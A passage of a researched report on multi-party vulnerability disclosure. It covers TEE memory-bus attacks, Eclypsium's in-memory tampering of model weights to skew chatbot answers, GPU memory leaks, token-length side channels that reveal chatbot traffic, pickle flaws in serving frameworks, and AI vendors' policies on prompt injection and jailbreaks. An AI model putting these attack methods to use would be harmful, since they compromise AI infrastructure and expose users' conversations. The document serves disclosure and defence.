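| Response | Out of scope | Acknowledged the issue and was reportedly preparing a statement | Out of scope, no firmware update planned |

Intel thanked the six researchers by name in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) and wrote that their work "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on physical attacks of this type. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* cites an AMD security bulletin and describes AMD's position as "also out of scope".

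The most obvious consequence of ruling an attack out of scope is that nobody issues a fix. For existing chips, the decision made little difference, because Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption through microcode, the low-level code that a processor loads when it starts. It may matter more for future chips. According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap researchers suggested several remedies, including non-deterministic encryption, more randomness in each encrypted block, and faster memory buses. Only chip and server makers can build most of these, and a company that has ruled an attack out of scope has less reason to spend money on stopping it.

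Intel also assigned no CVE identifier, so operators who track flaws by number could miss this attack, as they could miss GPUThor. The lack of a fix also affects attestation. A machine keeps the status "UpToDate" as long as its owner has installed the available updates. Intel has no update for this weakness, so a machine with an interposer attached can still report the best possible status. A remote customer may take this status to mean that the machine is safe, when it only means that the available patches are installed.

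Researchers may also lose a bounty, since a vendor has little reason to pay for a report it does not regard as a vulnerability, and hardware research costs money even with second-hand equipment. The larger difficulty is deciding when to publish, because after an "out of scope" answer there is no patch to wait for. Project Zero publishes when a vendor refuses a fix, but the TEE.fail team waited at least 181 days after telling Intel. They may still have been extending the attack to the other companies' products, which would explain why AMD was told last.

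The time that the chips' customers need to respond is a better guide to the length of such an embargo. Companies that run services on TEEs could act even though Intel and AMD would not, for example by checking where their machines were, but only if somebody told them about the attack. When a vendor declines a report, the most important recipients may therefore be the companies that use the product, even though they have no formal process for receiving reports about it.

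### What the vendors promised and what their customers promised

Intel and AMD excluded physical attacks before 2025. Chuang and colleagues cite documents from the two companies, dated 2020 to 2022, for the position that general-purpose TEEs do not fully protect against someone with physical access. The vendors designed server TEEs for data centres and left physical security to the operator. A large cloud company has guards, locks and cameras, which an employee would have to get past to attach an interposer.

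Stronger memory encryption would also slow servers down. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted attacks of this kind because the processor mixed a value that changed with every write into the encryption, so the same data looked different each time. But the processor has to keep track of these values, which takes space and time. That design supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, and Intel wanted servers to support a terabyte, roughly 2,000 times as much. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for defending TEEs against physical attacks, Intel discontinued the PC version partly for performance reasons. The slowdown would affect every customer, including the many who face no realistic risk from an interposer.

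However, some services built on these chips adopted TEEs precisely so that customers would not have to trust the operator. Several blockchain networks are "permissionless", meaning that anyone may add a machine, anywhere, if it presents a valid attestation. The operator may then be a stranger with a server at home, who has both physical access and a reason to cheat. BuilderNet, a service for assembling blocks of Ethereum transactions, processes millions of dollars in value each month, and Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could steal its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

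These services knew that researchers had broken TEEs before, but they often argued that such attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite a 2025 document from Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, as an example. Every Secret Network validator (a machine that processes the network's transactions) holds the same master key inside its TEE. The team extracted a key from one validator's TEE that gave access to the master key, so one dishonest participant with an interposer could have exposed everyone's data.

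Press coverage put much of the blame on the companies using TEEs. An Ars Technica article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, referred to "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among companies large and small. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the cryptographer Schneier (2025) blamed the technology itself. He conceded that the attacks need physical access but wrote that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against."

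Schneier is right about why many people buy TEEs, but not about what Intel and AMD had promised. Part of the confusion comes from the word "operator". The vendors promise protection from an operator who misuses the server's software, such as by taking over the operating system. A customer who hears "protection from the operator" will reasonably assume that this includes an operator who opens the case. The customer can't correct this impression from the attestation, which identifies the chip and the software but not the building they are in. A sentence in a white paper is a poor way to tell customers that physical attacks are excluded when a service provider's sales page implies the opposite.

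This gives researchers a reason to publish even when the vendor's position is correct. Operators had judged the risk partly by assuming that a memory-bus attack was expensive. TEE.fail gave them a better estimate of the cost, which they could use whether or not Intel changed its scope.

### Eclypsium's altered chatbot

A year later, on 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of a new attacker model. It changed a language model's weights after the model had been loaded into a server. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA was its partner in the work.

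Companies can check a model before they run it, for instance by confirming that the file has not changed since its developer signed it. Those checks finish before the model starts answering questions. While it answers, its weights are in server or GPU memory, where other parts of the machine may be able to reach them. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes a report that warns of an "integrity gap" between the model the operator checked and the one producing answers.

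Eclypsium raised a model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. It also made a model advise a patient with chest pain to stay at home rather than seek immediate care. The report describes subtler possible effects, such as a coding model that favours unsafe software components or weakens the checks that a program makes on security certificates, according to Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*. A slight preference for bad code could go unnoticed for much longer than a wrong medical answer.

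The attack has demanding conditions. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of CNN's reporting, explains that the attacker first needs access to one of two components. One is the data processing unit, which handles a server's network traffic and can have access to its memory. The other is the baseboard management controller, a small computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. Certain protections must also be off. An attacker who meets these conditions already has great power over the machine, and Eclypsium showed that this power includes quietly changing a model's output.

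NVIDIA disputed how much this mattered in practice. Its spokesperson said that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block such attacks, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. Eclypsium said that the controls work only as well as operators configure and use them. These positions are compatible, since both companies accept that the attack works when the protections are off. They still dispute how often operators leave them off, and neither offered figures. The GPUThor team had found a cloud provider whose customers could not turn on error correction, so it would be unwise to assume that an available protection is always in use.

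Eclypsium briefed the US National Security Agency and CISA, and gave the story to CNN as an exclusive. At CNN's request, two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings and judged them credible. Eclypsium said that the scenario was not unique to NVIDIA's hardware. Going to government agencies and the press makes sense for a finding about how operators configure many kinds of server, since no single patch would fix the problem. The agencies can warn operators of important systems and tell them which settings to check.

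The experts' review was useful because Eclypsium and NVIDIA both had a stake in how the demonstration was received. Eclypsium sells monitoring for AI infrastructure and had earlier joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. It would benefit if customers worried more about server hardware, while NVIDIA would benefit if they believed its protections were sufficient. These interests are a reason to pay attention to the demonstration's conditions, though they do not make it wrong. CNN's headline for the story by Lyngaas (2026), *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, mentions none of those conditions.

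### Do researchers invent unrealistic attackers?

Vendors sometimes suspect that researchers begin with an impressive result and then invent an attacker who could achieve it. Paper reviewers reward novelty, and researchers can always assume the attacker has a little more access. Vendors write scope statements partly to avoid having to respond to every imaginable attacker, which would leave them less time for the ones who break into systems.

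Jakub Breier and Xiaolu Hou reviewed common fault attack techniques in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (2022), including voltage and clock glitches, electromagnetic pulses, lasers and Rowhammer. They concluded that attackers can use these techniques against most widely used processor architectures, often with equipment that costs less than $1,000. They consider the attacks practical in many situations, especially when the attacker has physical access to the device.

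In their 2023 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers of machine learning systems usually rely on simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given low priority to defences against sophisticated ones. The title refers to the mathematics that researchers use to find the smallest change that will fool a model. They asked researchers to specify their threat models precisely and to consider the resources an attack requires.

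Breier and Hou show that many fault attacks are affordable, but Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether anybody would choose such an attack when an easier one is available. An attacker who can bribe an administrator for a copy of a model's weights has no reason to inject faults with a laser. The backdoor that Hommes and colleagues trigger with a physical fault is open to a similar doubt, since the attacker must tamper with the model beforehand and get close to the device later, and few attackers will manage both.

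By this test, TEE.fail is realistic on a permissionless network and much less so in a large cloud company's data centre. The owner of a machine on a permissionless network already has physical access and control of the operating system, and may be able to make money by cheating. The owner may also have no easier way to get the secrets, because the TEE is designed to block software attacks. In the data centre, an employee would have to install the interposer and change the operating system without anyone noticing. Reported attack times range from three minutes to about fifteen, but they don't include getting a device into a guarded building and out again.

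The published demonstrations used a non-production copy of BuilderNet and a test network, and the accounts of them describe no criminal use. But the absence of known thefts does not prove that none have happened, because an operator who steals a key in private, on a machine that still reports "UpToDate", may leave nothing for the victim to find. Researchers can reasonably report an attack before anyone has used it, provided they say who could carry it out and what that person would need.

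### How an attacker model gains acceptance

Memory-bus attackers have become credible probably mainly because the equipment now costs less. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone listening to the bus could learn a TEE's secrets. Their attack, Membuster, inferred what the program was doing from the pattern of memory addresses, which the processor sent unencrypted, so it didn't need to decrypt anything. Vendors could still regard such an attacker as exotic because published estimates put the equipment at about $170,000.

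| Attack | Made public | What the attacker did on the memory bus | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster | 2020 | Followed unencrypted addresses | About $170,000 |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Compared encrypted data (DDR4) | $50 to $1,000 for this and Battering RAM |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Redirected memory addresses (DDR4) | See WireTap |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Compared encrypted data (DDR5) | Under $1,000 |

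The range for WireTap and Battering RAM comes from Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. Chuang and colleagues consider the $170,000 estimate far too high, and much of their saving came from using old logic analysers (instruments that record electrical signals) not designed for this purpose. So part of the fall from $170,000 to $1,000 reflects a better estimate rather than five years of technical progress. The earlier figure may have given vendors and operators false confidence.

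WireTap and Battering RAM were developed independently at different universities and used different methods, but both exploited deterministic encryption on the same kind of server. A third attack later worked on newer memory and on a second manufacturer's chips. Together, these attacks are much harder to dismiss than a single one, which could have depended on a team's unusual skill or a peculiar machine.

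A real incident would probably persuade vendors faster than any paper. Without one, customers have started to protect themselves against the attacker. Chuang and colleagues report that, since the disclosure, services appear to have moved towards checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility before trusting its attestation. A stricter check accepts only specific processors that somebody has confirmed are in a safe place. Several blockchain services are building such checks.

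By September 2026, new designs assumed an attacker with an interposer. *TEE Anchor* aims to defend against TEE.fail and Battering RAM, and considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. As its subtitle indicates, it relies instead on "organizational endorsement", so a customer needs an organisation's endorsement as well as the chip's signature. Like the location checks, this supports the vendors' assumption that somebody trustworthy guards the machine. It also removes some of the benefit of TEEs, because the customer must again trust the people who run the building.

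Intel and AMD thus still exclude this attacker, while some of their customers treat it as in scope. A more informative scope statement would narrow the gap without committing either company to a fix. It could list the equipment and time that a known attack requires, much as smart-card evaluators do when they rate attacks. It could also list the uses for which the chip is unsuitable. A service that admits machines from strangers could then see that the chip maker had never offered a protection before promising it to its own users.

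## When one finding affects many companies

The TEE.fail team had to tell three chip makers, and told them one at a time. Findings about AI systems often affect more companies, because a different company may supply each layer of a chatbot, including the memory chips, the serving framework (software that loads a model and handles requests), and the user-facing application. Banerjee and colleagues note that these companies do not necessarily trust one another. Whoever finds a shared flaw has to decide how many of them to tell. Leaving out a company keeps its customers unprotected, but any company that is told may leak the finding.

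### Who can fix a shared flaw

LeftoverLocals is a flaw in several makers' GPUs, and only some of the companies in this chain could do anything about it. A GPU has a small, fast working area called local memory, which programs use in turn. The affected GPUs did not reliably clear this area between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. The table draws on *LeftoverLocals* (2024), an account by Trail of Bits, the security company that found the flaw.

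| Layer | What it could do about LeftoverLocals |
|---|---|
| Memory maker | Nothing, because the leaking memory is part of the GPU itself |
| Chip maker | Fix it, by making the GPU clear local memory between programs |
| Driver developer, often the chip maker | Fix it, provided no other program can run before the clearing is complete |
| Serving framework and its libraries | Reduce it, by clearing the memory at the end of each calculation |
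| Cloud company | Reduce it, by not letting customers share a GPU |
| Model developer | Exposed, since leaked weights can identify the model |
| Application developer and users | Exposed, and can only install other people's updates |

Even those who could fix the flaw might do it badly. An open-source driver for AMD's GPUs already cleared local memory, but it did so in a separate step, and an attacker's program could run just before that step. CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, expected a solution to require chip makers, library providers, programmers, system integrators and standards bodies. A researcher has no single place to report a flaw to all of them. The FLARE-AI study found the same problem for AI flaws generally.

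### Every extra party may leak

Telling more companies about a finding usually improves the response, which is why the Toronto team told cloud companies as well as NVIDIA about GPUBreach. But with each added company, more engineers and managers learn of the finding, and more mailboxes contain it.

In a simple model, the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of parties that know the secret. Suppose each of n parties has a probability p of leaking it before publication, independently of the others. The probability that all of them keep it is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 2 per cent, that probability is 90 per cent for 5 parties, 67 per cent for 20 and 36 per cent for 50. With 35 or more parties, a leak is more likely than not.

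A longer embargo also makes a leak more likely. If each party's 2 per cent chance of leaking covers three months, a six-month embargo raises it to roughly 4 per cent, and the chance that none of 20 parties leaks falls from 67 to 45 per cent.

The 2 per cent is only an illustration, and independence is a simplification. Companies share mailing lists, contractors and code repositories, so one breach may expose several of them together. This makes complete secrecy more likely than the formula implies. In the extreme case, where 50 companies can leak only through one shared channel and that channel has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the secret has a 98 per cent chance of being kept. Other connections make secrecy less likely. People may take less care of a secret that they think everyone already has, which raises p as n grows. A company that ships its fix early also gives outsiders a clue, however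 careful the others are.

Still, the model is useful for deciding whether to tell one more company, which is usually the practical question. Going from 20 parties to 21 lowers the chance that the finding stays secret by about 1.3 percentage points. That added risk is worth taking to include a large cloud provider, but not to include a reseller who can do nothing until the patch comes out. The finder can also stagger the reports. If 5 companies know for 90 days and another 45 learn only in the last 9, the chance of secrecy is about 83 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if all 50 know from the start. However, the late group then has little time to test anything.

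### Meltdown and Spectre

The disclosure of the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre set the pattern for hardware disclosures on this scale. Processors execute some instructions before knowing whether they will be needed. If they aren't needed, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache (a small, fast memory), and an attacker can use those traces to read data that should be out of reach. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's processors, while Spectre also affected those of AMD and Arm.

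Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to the three companies on 1 June 2017, and other researchers found both flaws independently in the following months. The chip makers could not deal with the problem alone. Operating-system developers had to separate the system's memory more strictly from that of ordinary programs, browser makers had to make timers less precise, and cloud companies had to restart large numbers of servers. The parties agreed to publish on 9 January 2018.

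The companies had to publish six days early because the fix revealed the flaw. Linux developers work in public, and late in 2017 they rushed through a large change to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The change slowed computers and came with little explanation, so observers began to suspect a serious hardware flaw. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the change, and mentioned speculative memory access as the reason. The Register reported the flaw on 2 January, and the companies published the details the next day.

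Many organisations that needed a warning had received none. Smaller cloud companies had to start work on the day of the announcement. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, heard nothing in advance, and their leader, Theo de Raadt, called the process selective disclosure. FreeBSD's developers had only a few days. Intel had not told the US government, and The Wall Street Journal reported that some of Intel's large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, had known earlier. CERT/CC also learned of the flaws from the public announcement. It first advised users to replace their processors, but soon advised them to install updates instead.

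People inside the embargo also complained. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that Intel had kept the companies that distribute Linux from working together, so they worked on separate fixes. Seven months of secrecy had also failed to produce a reliable fix, and on 22 January 2018 Intel asked customers to stop installing its first microcode updates because some machines were restarting unexpectedly. US senators criticised the companies' handling of the affair at a hearing that July.

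The complaints led to some changes. Since 2019 the Linux kernel project has had a written procedure for embargoed hardware flaws, under which a chip maker contacts a small team that can bring in the developers it needs. The flaws have been harder to eliminate. Jungco (2026) reports in *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* that researchers used Spectre to extract a login token they had planted in another program on the same Cloudflare server. They leaked data at up to 12 bits per second on the company's live service, and Cloudflare says it has since mitigated the technique.

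### What FIRST recommends

FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is an international association whose members handle security incidents for companies and governments. It published *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* in 2017 and revised it in 2020. Much of the guidelines' advice is about preparing before anyone finds a flaw. Vendors should know whose components they use and who uses theirs, and have security contacts at those companies.

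When a report arrives, FIRST wants the parties to agree early on who will be told and when they will publish, and to tell each other if plans change. They should bring in a coordinator when the finder or vendor cannot reach everyone. They should also limit the time between the first public information and the fix, and prepare for an early leak, for instance by having advisories ready.

By this standard, the Meltdown and Spectre embargo handled contacts badly, because a coordinator existed and nobody used it. But FIRST cannot say exactly whom to include in a particular case. Its guidance is voluntary, and it asks vendors both to involve those who need to act and to keep the group small. A company may use the request for a small group to justify excluding a rival.

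### LeftoverLocals and the GPU makers

Trail of Bits used a coordinator from the beginning. On 8 September 2023 it sent its LeftoverLocals report to CERT/CC, which contacted the GPU makers. Google, Microsoft and the Khronos Group, the industry body that maintains several standards for programming GPUs, joined the discussions later. *CVE-2023-4969 hw* (2023), an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker, dates from 4 December, so at least one Linux distributor was working on the flaw six weeks before publication. CERT/CC had planned to publish on 11 December, but vendors asked for more time, and Trail of Bits moved the date to 16 January 2024, giving them 125 days in all.

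The researchers tested 11 devices from seven makers, using one program to leave recognisable values in local memory and another to look for them. They then demonstrated the risk by spying on a chatbot. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop graphics card, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time the attacker's program ran, or about 181 megabytes over one query to a seven-billion-parameter model. That was enough to identify which public model the victim was running and to reconstruct its answers with few errors.

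The team demonstrated the attack under favourable conditions. It replaced one part of the victim's software with a version that made the attack simpler, though it says a more complicated attack would work without this change. The attacker also had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which large cloud companies seldom allow. The danger was greater on shared university or company servers, and on personal computers and phones, where one application could spy on another.

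| Company | Position when the flaw became public |
|---|---|
| AMD | Confirmed that its devices were affected and was still considering mitigations |
| Apple | Replied three days before publication; had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 laptop still appeared to leak |
| Qualcomm | Had a firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | Had released a fix in December; Google found that some of its GPUs leaked |
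| NVIDIA and Arm | Said that their current devices were not affected |
| Intel | Had not replied; the device tested did not leak |

NVIDIA's GPUs may have been unaffected because academics had found similar leaks in them years earlier. If so, its competitors could have checked their own products then. Trail of Bits had tested an Imagination device and found no leak, but two days before publication it learned that Google had found Imagination products to be affected. A small group of researchers can't test every product, and the extra companies supplied some of the evidence the team lacked.

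Khronos was also useful because its Vulkan standard requires GPU software to respect the operating system's rules about which programs can see each other's memory. A GPU maker that supports Vulkan has accepted this requirement, so it would find it harder to call LeftoverLocals out of scope. Intel and AMD, by contrast, could answer TEE.fail by saying they had never promised to protect against such an attack.

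AMD's repair took far longer than the embargo. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the company began releasing a new operating mode in May 2024 that clears the memory and stops programs from running side by side. The mode can slow the GPU down and is off unless an administrator turns it on. In July 2025, AMD was still aiming to deliver it for some older cards in October, 21 months after the finding was published. Waiting to publish until every AMD product had the mode would have made the embargo about six times as long.

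AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* covers a later, related leak in global memory, the GPU's main store. The Linux kernel has mitigated it since version 6.10. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports that users' prompts can remain in the serving software's memory after it has answered, even while it handles requests from other customers. The software makes several copies of each prompt, then releases the memory without erasing it. GPU makers can't fix this, so a finder would have to draw up a new list of companies to notify.

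### Reading encrypted chatbot traffic

Most chatbots send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Encryption hides the text but not the size of each message, so someone watching the network, such as an internet provider or a person on the same Wi-Fi, can work out how long each token is. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to reconstruct text from these lengths.

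The researchers reported accurately reconstructing 27 per cent of the opening segments of ChatGPT's responses and inferring the topic of 53 per cent. An opening segment is roughly the first sentence, where chatbots tend to use stock phrases. For whole responses, the figures were about 9 and 38 per cent. The 53 per cent figure for opening segments fell to 28 per cent when the questions covered subjects absent from the training data. An eavesdropper would therefore get many responses wrong and have no sure way to tell which, but even a partly correct guess about a medical question could do harm.

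The team notified every company whose service it had examined, starting on 1 February 2024, and published 42 days later. Most had acknowledged and fixed the problem within a month, largely because the fix was easy by hardware standards. A provider can add random padding to each message or send several tokens together. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic had not responded to repeated messages over six weeks.

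One company could also reduce the risk for others. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes how the company padded the output of its own AI service, then did the same in a gateway through which customers reach other companies' models. This protects the connection between Cloudflare and the user even if the model's provider has done nothing. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that the attack's accuracy varied greatly with other prompts and models.

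A year later, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed in *Whisper Leak* that hiding individual words was not enough. They tried only to detect whether a user was asking about a chosen subject. They took 100 ways of asking whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages that came back.

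The classifiers scored at least 97 per cent on 17 of the 28 models tested, where 100 means perfect separation of the two groups. The researchers also estimated that if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the subject, an observer could catch between 5 and 20 per cent of those conversations on 17 of the models without a false alarm.

This projection is fragile, as McDonald and Bar Or partly acknowledge. Their test could easily miss a false alarm rate of one in 5,000 conversations, which would produce two false alarms for every real target at the projected ratio. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the share of alarms that are correct drops from 100 to 10.5 per cent when the observer tries to catch half of the target conversations rather than a fifth. A single false alarm in the test would cause a drop of about that size. The experiment is convincing evidence that the traffic reveals the subject,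 but much weaker evidence that a government could search a whole country's traffic without accusing innocent people.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. They write that they told 28 providers, but they tested 28 models from 11 companies, so the number may be a mistake. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined, and several never answered. In its announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft was more positive, naming the four companies that had acted and praising an "industry-wide response". Microsoft employed the researchers and was also one of the affected vendors, which may explain the tone, but it also gave them a professional security team to help contact the other vendors.

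The defences reduce the leak but don't eliminate it. Random padding lowered the classifier's score on one Microsoft-hosted model from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, a level the company no longer considers a practical risk. Sending five tokens together worked well for most models but barely helped with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Injecting fake messages doubles or triples the traffic. Providers that use none of these defences can turn off streaming, but this makes users wait. Researchers have also found further signals. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* describes an attack on speculative decoding, a method of generating text faster, that identified with over 75 per cent accuracy which of 50 prompts a user had sent.

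### ShadowMQ and copied code

*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes a flaw that developers copied from one another, whereas the GPU makers and chatbot providers had mostly made similar design choices independently. Several serving frameworks accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them, then decoded them with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. Anyone who could reach the right network port might take over the server, along with the model and the customers' data on it.

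Lumelsky, who works for the security company Oligo, first noticed the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. He and his colleagues then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. One of SGLang's vulnerable files began with a note that its developers had adapted it from vLLM. Oligo also found thousands of openly reachable network ports using the same messaging library, some of which clearly belonged to working AI servers, but it did not show how many were vulnerable. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks.

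| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a safer format, October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer, safe engine the default, May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on each message's origin, May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes by November 2025 |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |

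Each project had to write its own fix, because copied code has no supplier to send an update. A company that installs a shared library can list it and watch for new versions, but developers who paste a file into their own project may forget where it came from, and the original author never learns that they have it.

CERT/CC announced more flaws of the same type in SGLang in March 2026, and the project fixed them in version 0.5.10. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described three further flaws and reported that the maintainers had not responded to the coordinator. On 16 July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another unprotected port that decoded messages with pickle, again with no patch and no reply. CERT/CC published six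 more flaws on 30 July after failing to coordinate with the project. The maintainers had started to replace pickle by then, but the unsafe setting was still the default.

According to Lumelsky, SGLang's adopters include xAI, LinkedIn and several of the largest cloud companies. They could protect themselves by changing the setting and keeping the service off untrusted networks, but only if they knew about the problem. CERT/CC's decision to publish without a patch was therefore sensible, even though it also informed attackers.

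### How one fix exposes other products

A security patch shows what its author thought was wrong, and if another product has the same code or design, the patch also shows that product's flaw. Meta's fix became public in October 2024, and vLLM's came seven months later. During that time, an attacker who read about Llama Stack could have searched other public frameworks for the same use of pickle, as Lumelsky did. The note about adapted code in SGLang would have made the search easier.

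Whisper Leak had a similar gap. OpenAI's fix added random text of varying length to its messages, in a field called "obfuscation". The change was visible in OpenAI's public software library by September 2025. Microsoft completed its fix in October, and other companies had none. Anyone familiar with the 2024 attack could have guessed the field's purpose and tested other chatbots for the same weakness.

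Announcing which companies have fixed a flaw can also reveal which have not. McDonald and Bar Or named the four companies that had acted but did not name any that had refused. However, they listed results for 11 companies, so readers can identify the other seven. Some of those seven may have fixed the problem later or judged their existing protection adequate, but an attacker would know which companies to target first.

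The usual solution is for all affected companies to release their fixes on the same day. Google planned to release its ChromeOS mitigations for LeftoverLocals on 16 January, the day the embargo ended. But if one company is ready after 30 days and another after 120, waiting leaves the first company's customers vulnerable for an extra 90 days to anyone who already knows the flaw. If the first company releases its fix immediately, attackers have up to 90 days to use what it reveals against the second company's customers. The better choice depends on how many people use each product, how much the patch reveals and how likely it is that someone else has found the flaw.

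Finders can avoid part of this dilemma by looking for copies of the flaw before the first patch appears. Oligo examined the other frameworks only after Meta had published its fix, so the projects could no longer all release their fixes on the same date.

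## Reporting channels at AI companies, and what they accept

Once researchers know which companies a flaw affects, they have to reach someone at each company who can act on it. They need to find a reporting address, check that the company accepts this kind of finding, fill in its form, wait for an answer and settle when to publish.

### Finding an address

Reporters usually start with security.txt, a standard file on a company's website that lists its security contact. Anthropic's file links to its policy and to a form on HackerOne, a platform that runs reporting programmes for other companies. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed its previous disclosure programme and sent reporters to its bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports, so older links may be out of date.

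Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such contacts at 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists compiled by the market research firm Gartner. They searched security.txt files, three bug bounty platforms, web search results and the companies' own sites. They found no channel for 96 vendors (36 per cent) and only a contact address for another 21. About 16 per cent had a disclosure policy but paid nothing, and 40 per cent ran a bounty. The researchers may have missed some channels, but those would probably also be hard for someone reporting a flaw to find.

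Eight per cent of companies that provide models lacked a reporting channel, compared with 68 per cent of those selling platforms for data science and machine learning. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot.

When a company has several addresses, researchers can also be unsure which to use. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. A report of a side channel that exposes users' conversations, for example, could plausibly go to the security, privacy or safety team.

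### Learning whether the finding is in scope

Only 48 of the 264 vendors, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues collected 140 statements from those policies, each accepting or excluding a particular kind of flaw. The table gives the counts for some of these kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model, often through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
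| Damage to the integrity of the system | 5 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and the 27 per cent acceptance rate for jailbreaks is based on only 11 statements. It is clearer that vendors generally accept flaws readily when they are described by what the attacker gains, such as another customer's data, and are more reluctant when they are described by what the model said.

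The study has no category for side channels or fault attacks, so someone reporting an implementation attack would do well to describe its consequence first. LeftoverLocals, for example, let one program read another's data, and recovering weights from a power trace is model extraction. A triage analyst can recognise these losses without having heard of either technique.

In explaining their exclusions, eight vendors in the study said they wanted a demonstrable security impact, and seven said they regarded the behaviour as expected. Five cited results that nobody could reproduce consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem. Google explained that it sends reports of abuse risks to a separate channel because these risks are "often inherent to product features". It also reasoned that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete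 fix may be infeasible.

This reasoning makes sense when a user has coaxed a chatbot into being rude. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct abusive text. The reasoning is much weaker when the answer helps the user hurt other people, because the harm extends well beyond the session. It would also excuse too many hardware flaws. A chip's power consumption inherently depends on the data it processes, but that doesn't reduce the harm to a customer whose model leaks that way.

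The study covers vendors' published policies, which may differ from what they do. For example, Cursor, a coding tool, had fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy did not mention AI. Intel was also among the 115 vendors whose policies neither welcomed nor excluded reports of AI flaws. The data end in August 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic opened new programmes.

### Why flaws in models fit the usual categories badly

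A conventional bug either lets an attacker in or doesn't, but people expect a model to make some mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses the example of a spam filter. Reporting one missed email to the vendor is of little use, and even thousands may only call for new training data. A simple method for getting any email past the filter, however, is worth reporting.

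Telling an expected error from a flaw can require statistics. For example, a malware detector's developer might state that it misses one malicious file in ten. In a fair sample of 100 malicious files, it should miss about 10, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. A report of 14 misses is weak evidence of a problem, while 30 would be very hard to explain by chance. If the researcher chose the files because the detector missed them, neither number is evidence about the error rate.

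Some implementation attacks present the same difficulty. Microsoft's padding weakened the Whisper Leak attack without stopping it, so an outsider could reasonably call the flaw unfixed even though the company was satisfied. Retraining a model can also reduce a flaw without removing it, and users of an online service often cannot tell which version they are using or repeat the original test on it. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends that machine learning disclosures do more to inform users, who bear the remaining risk.

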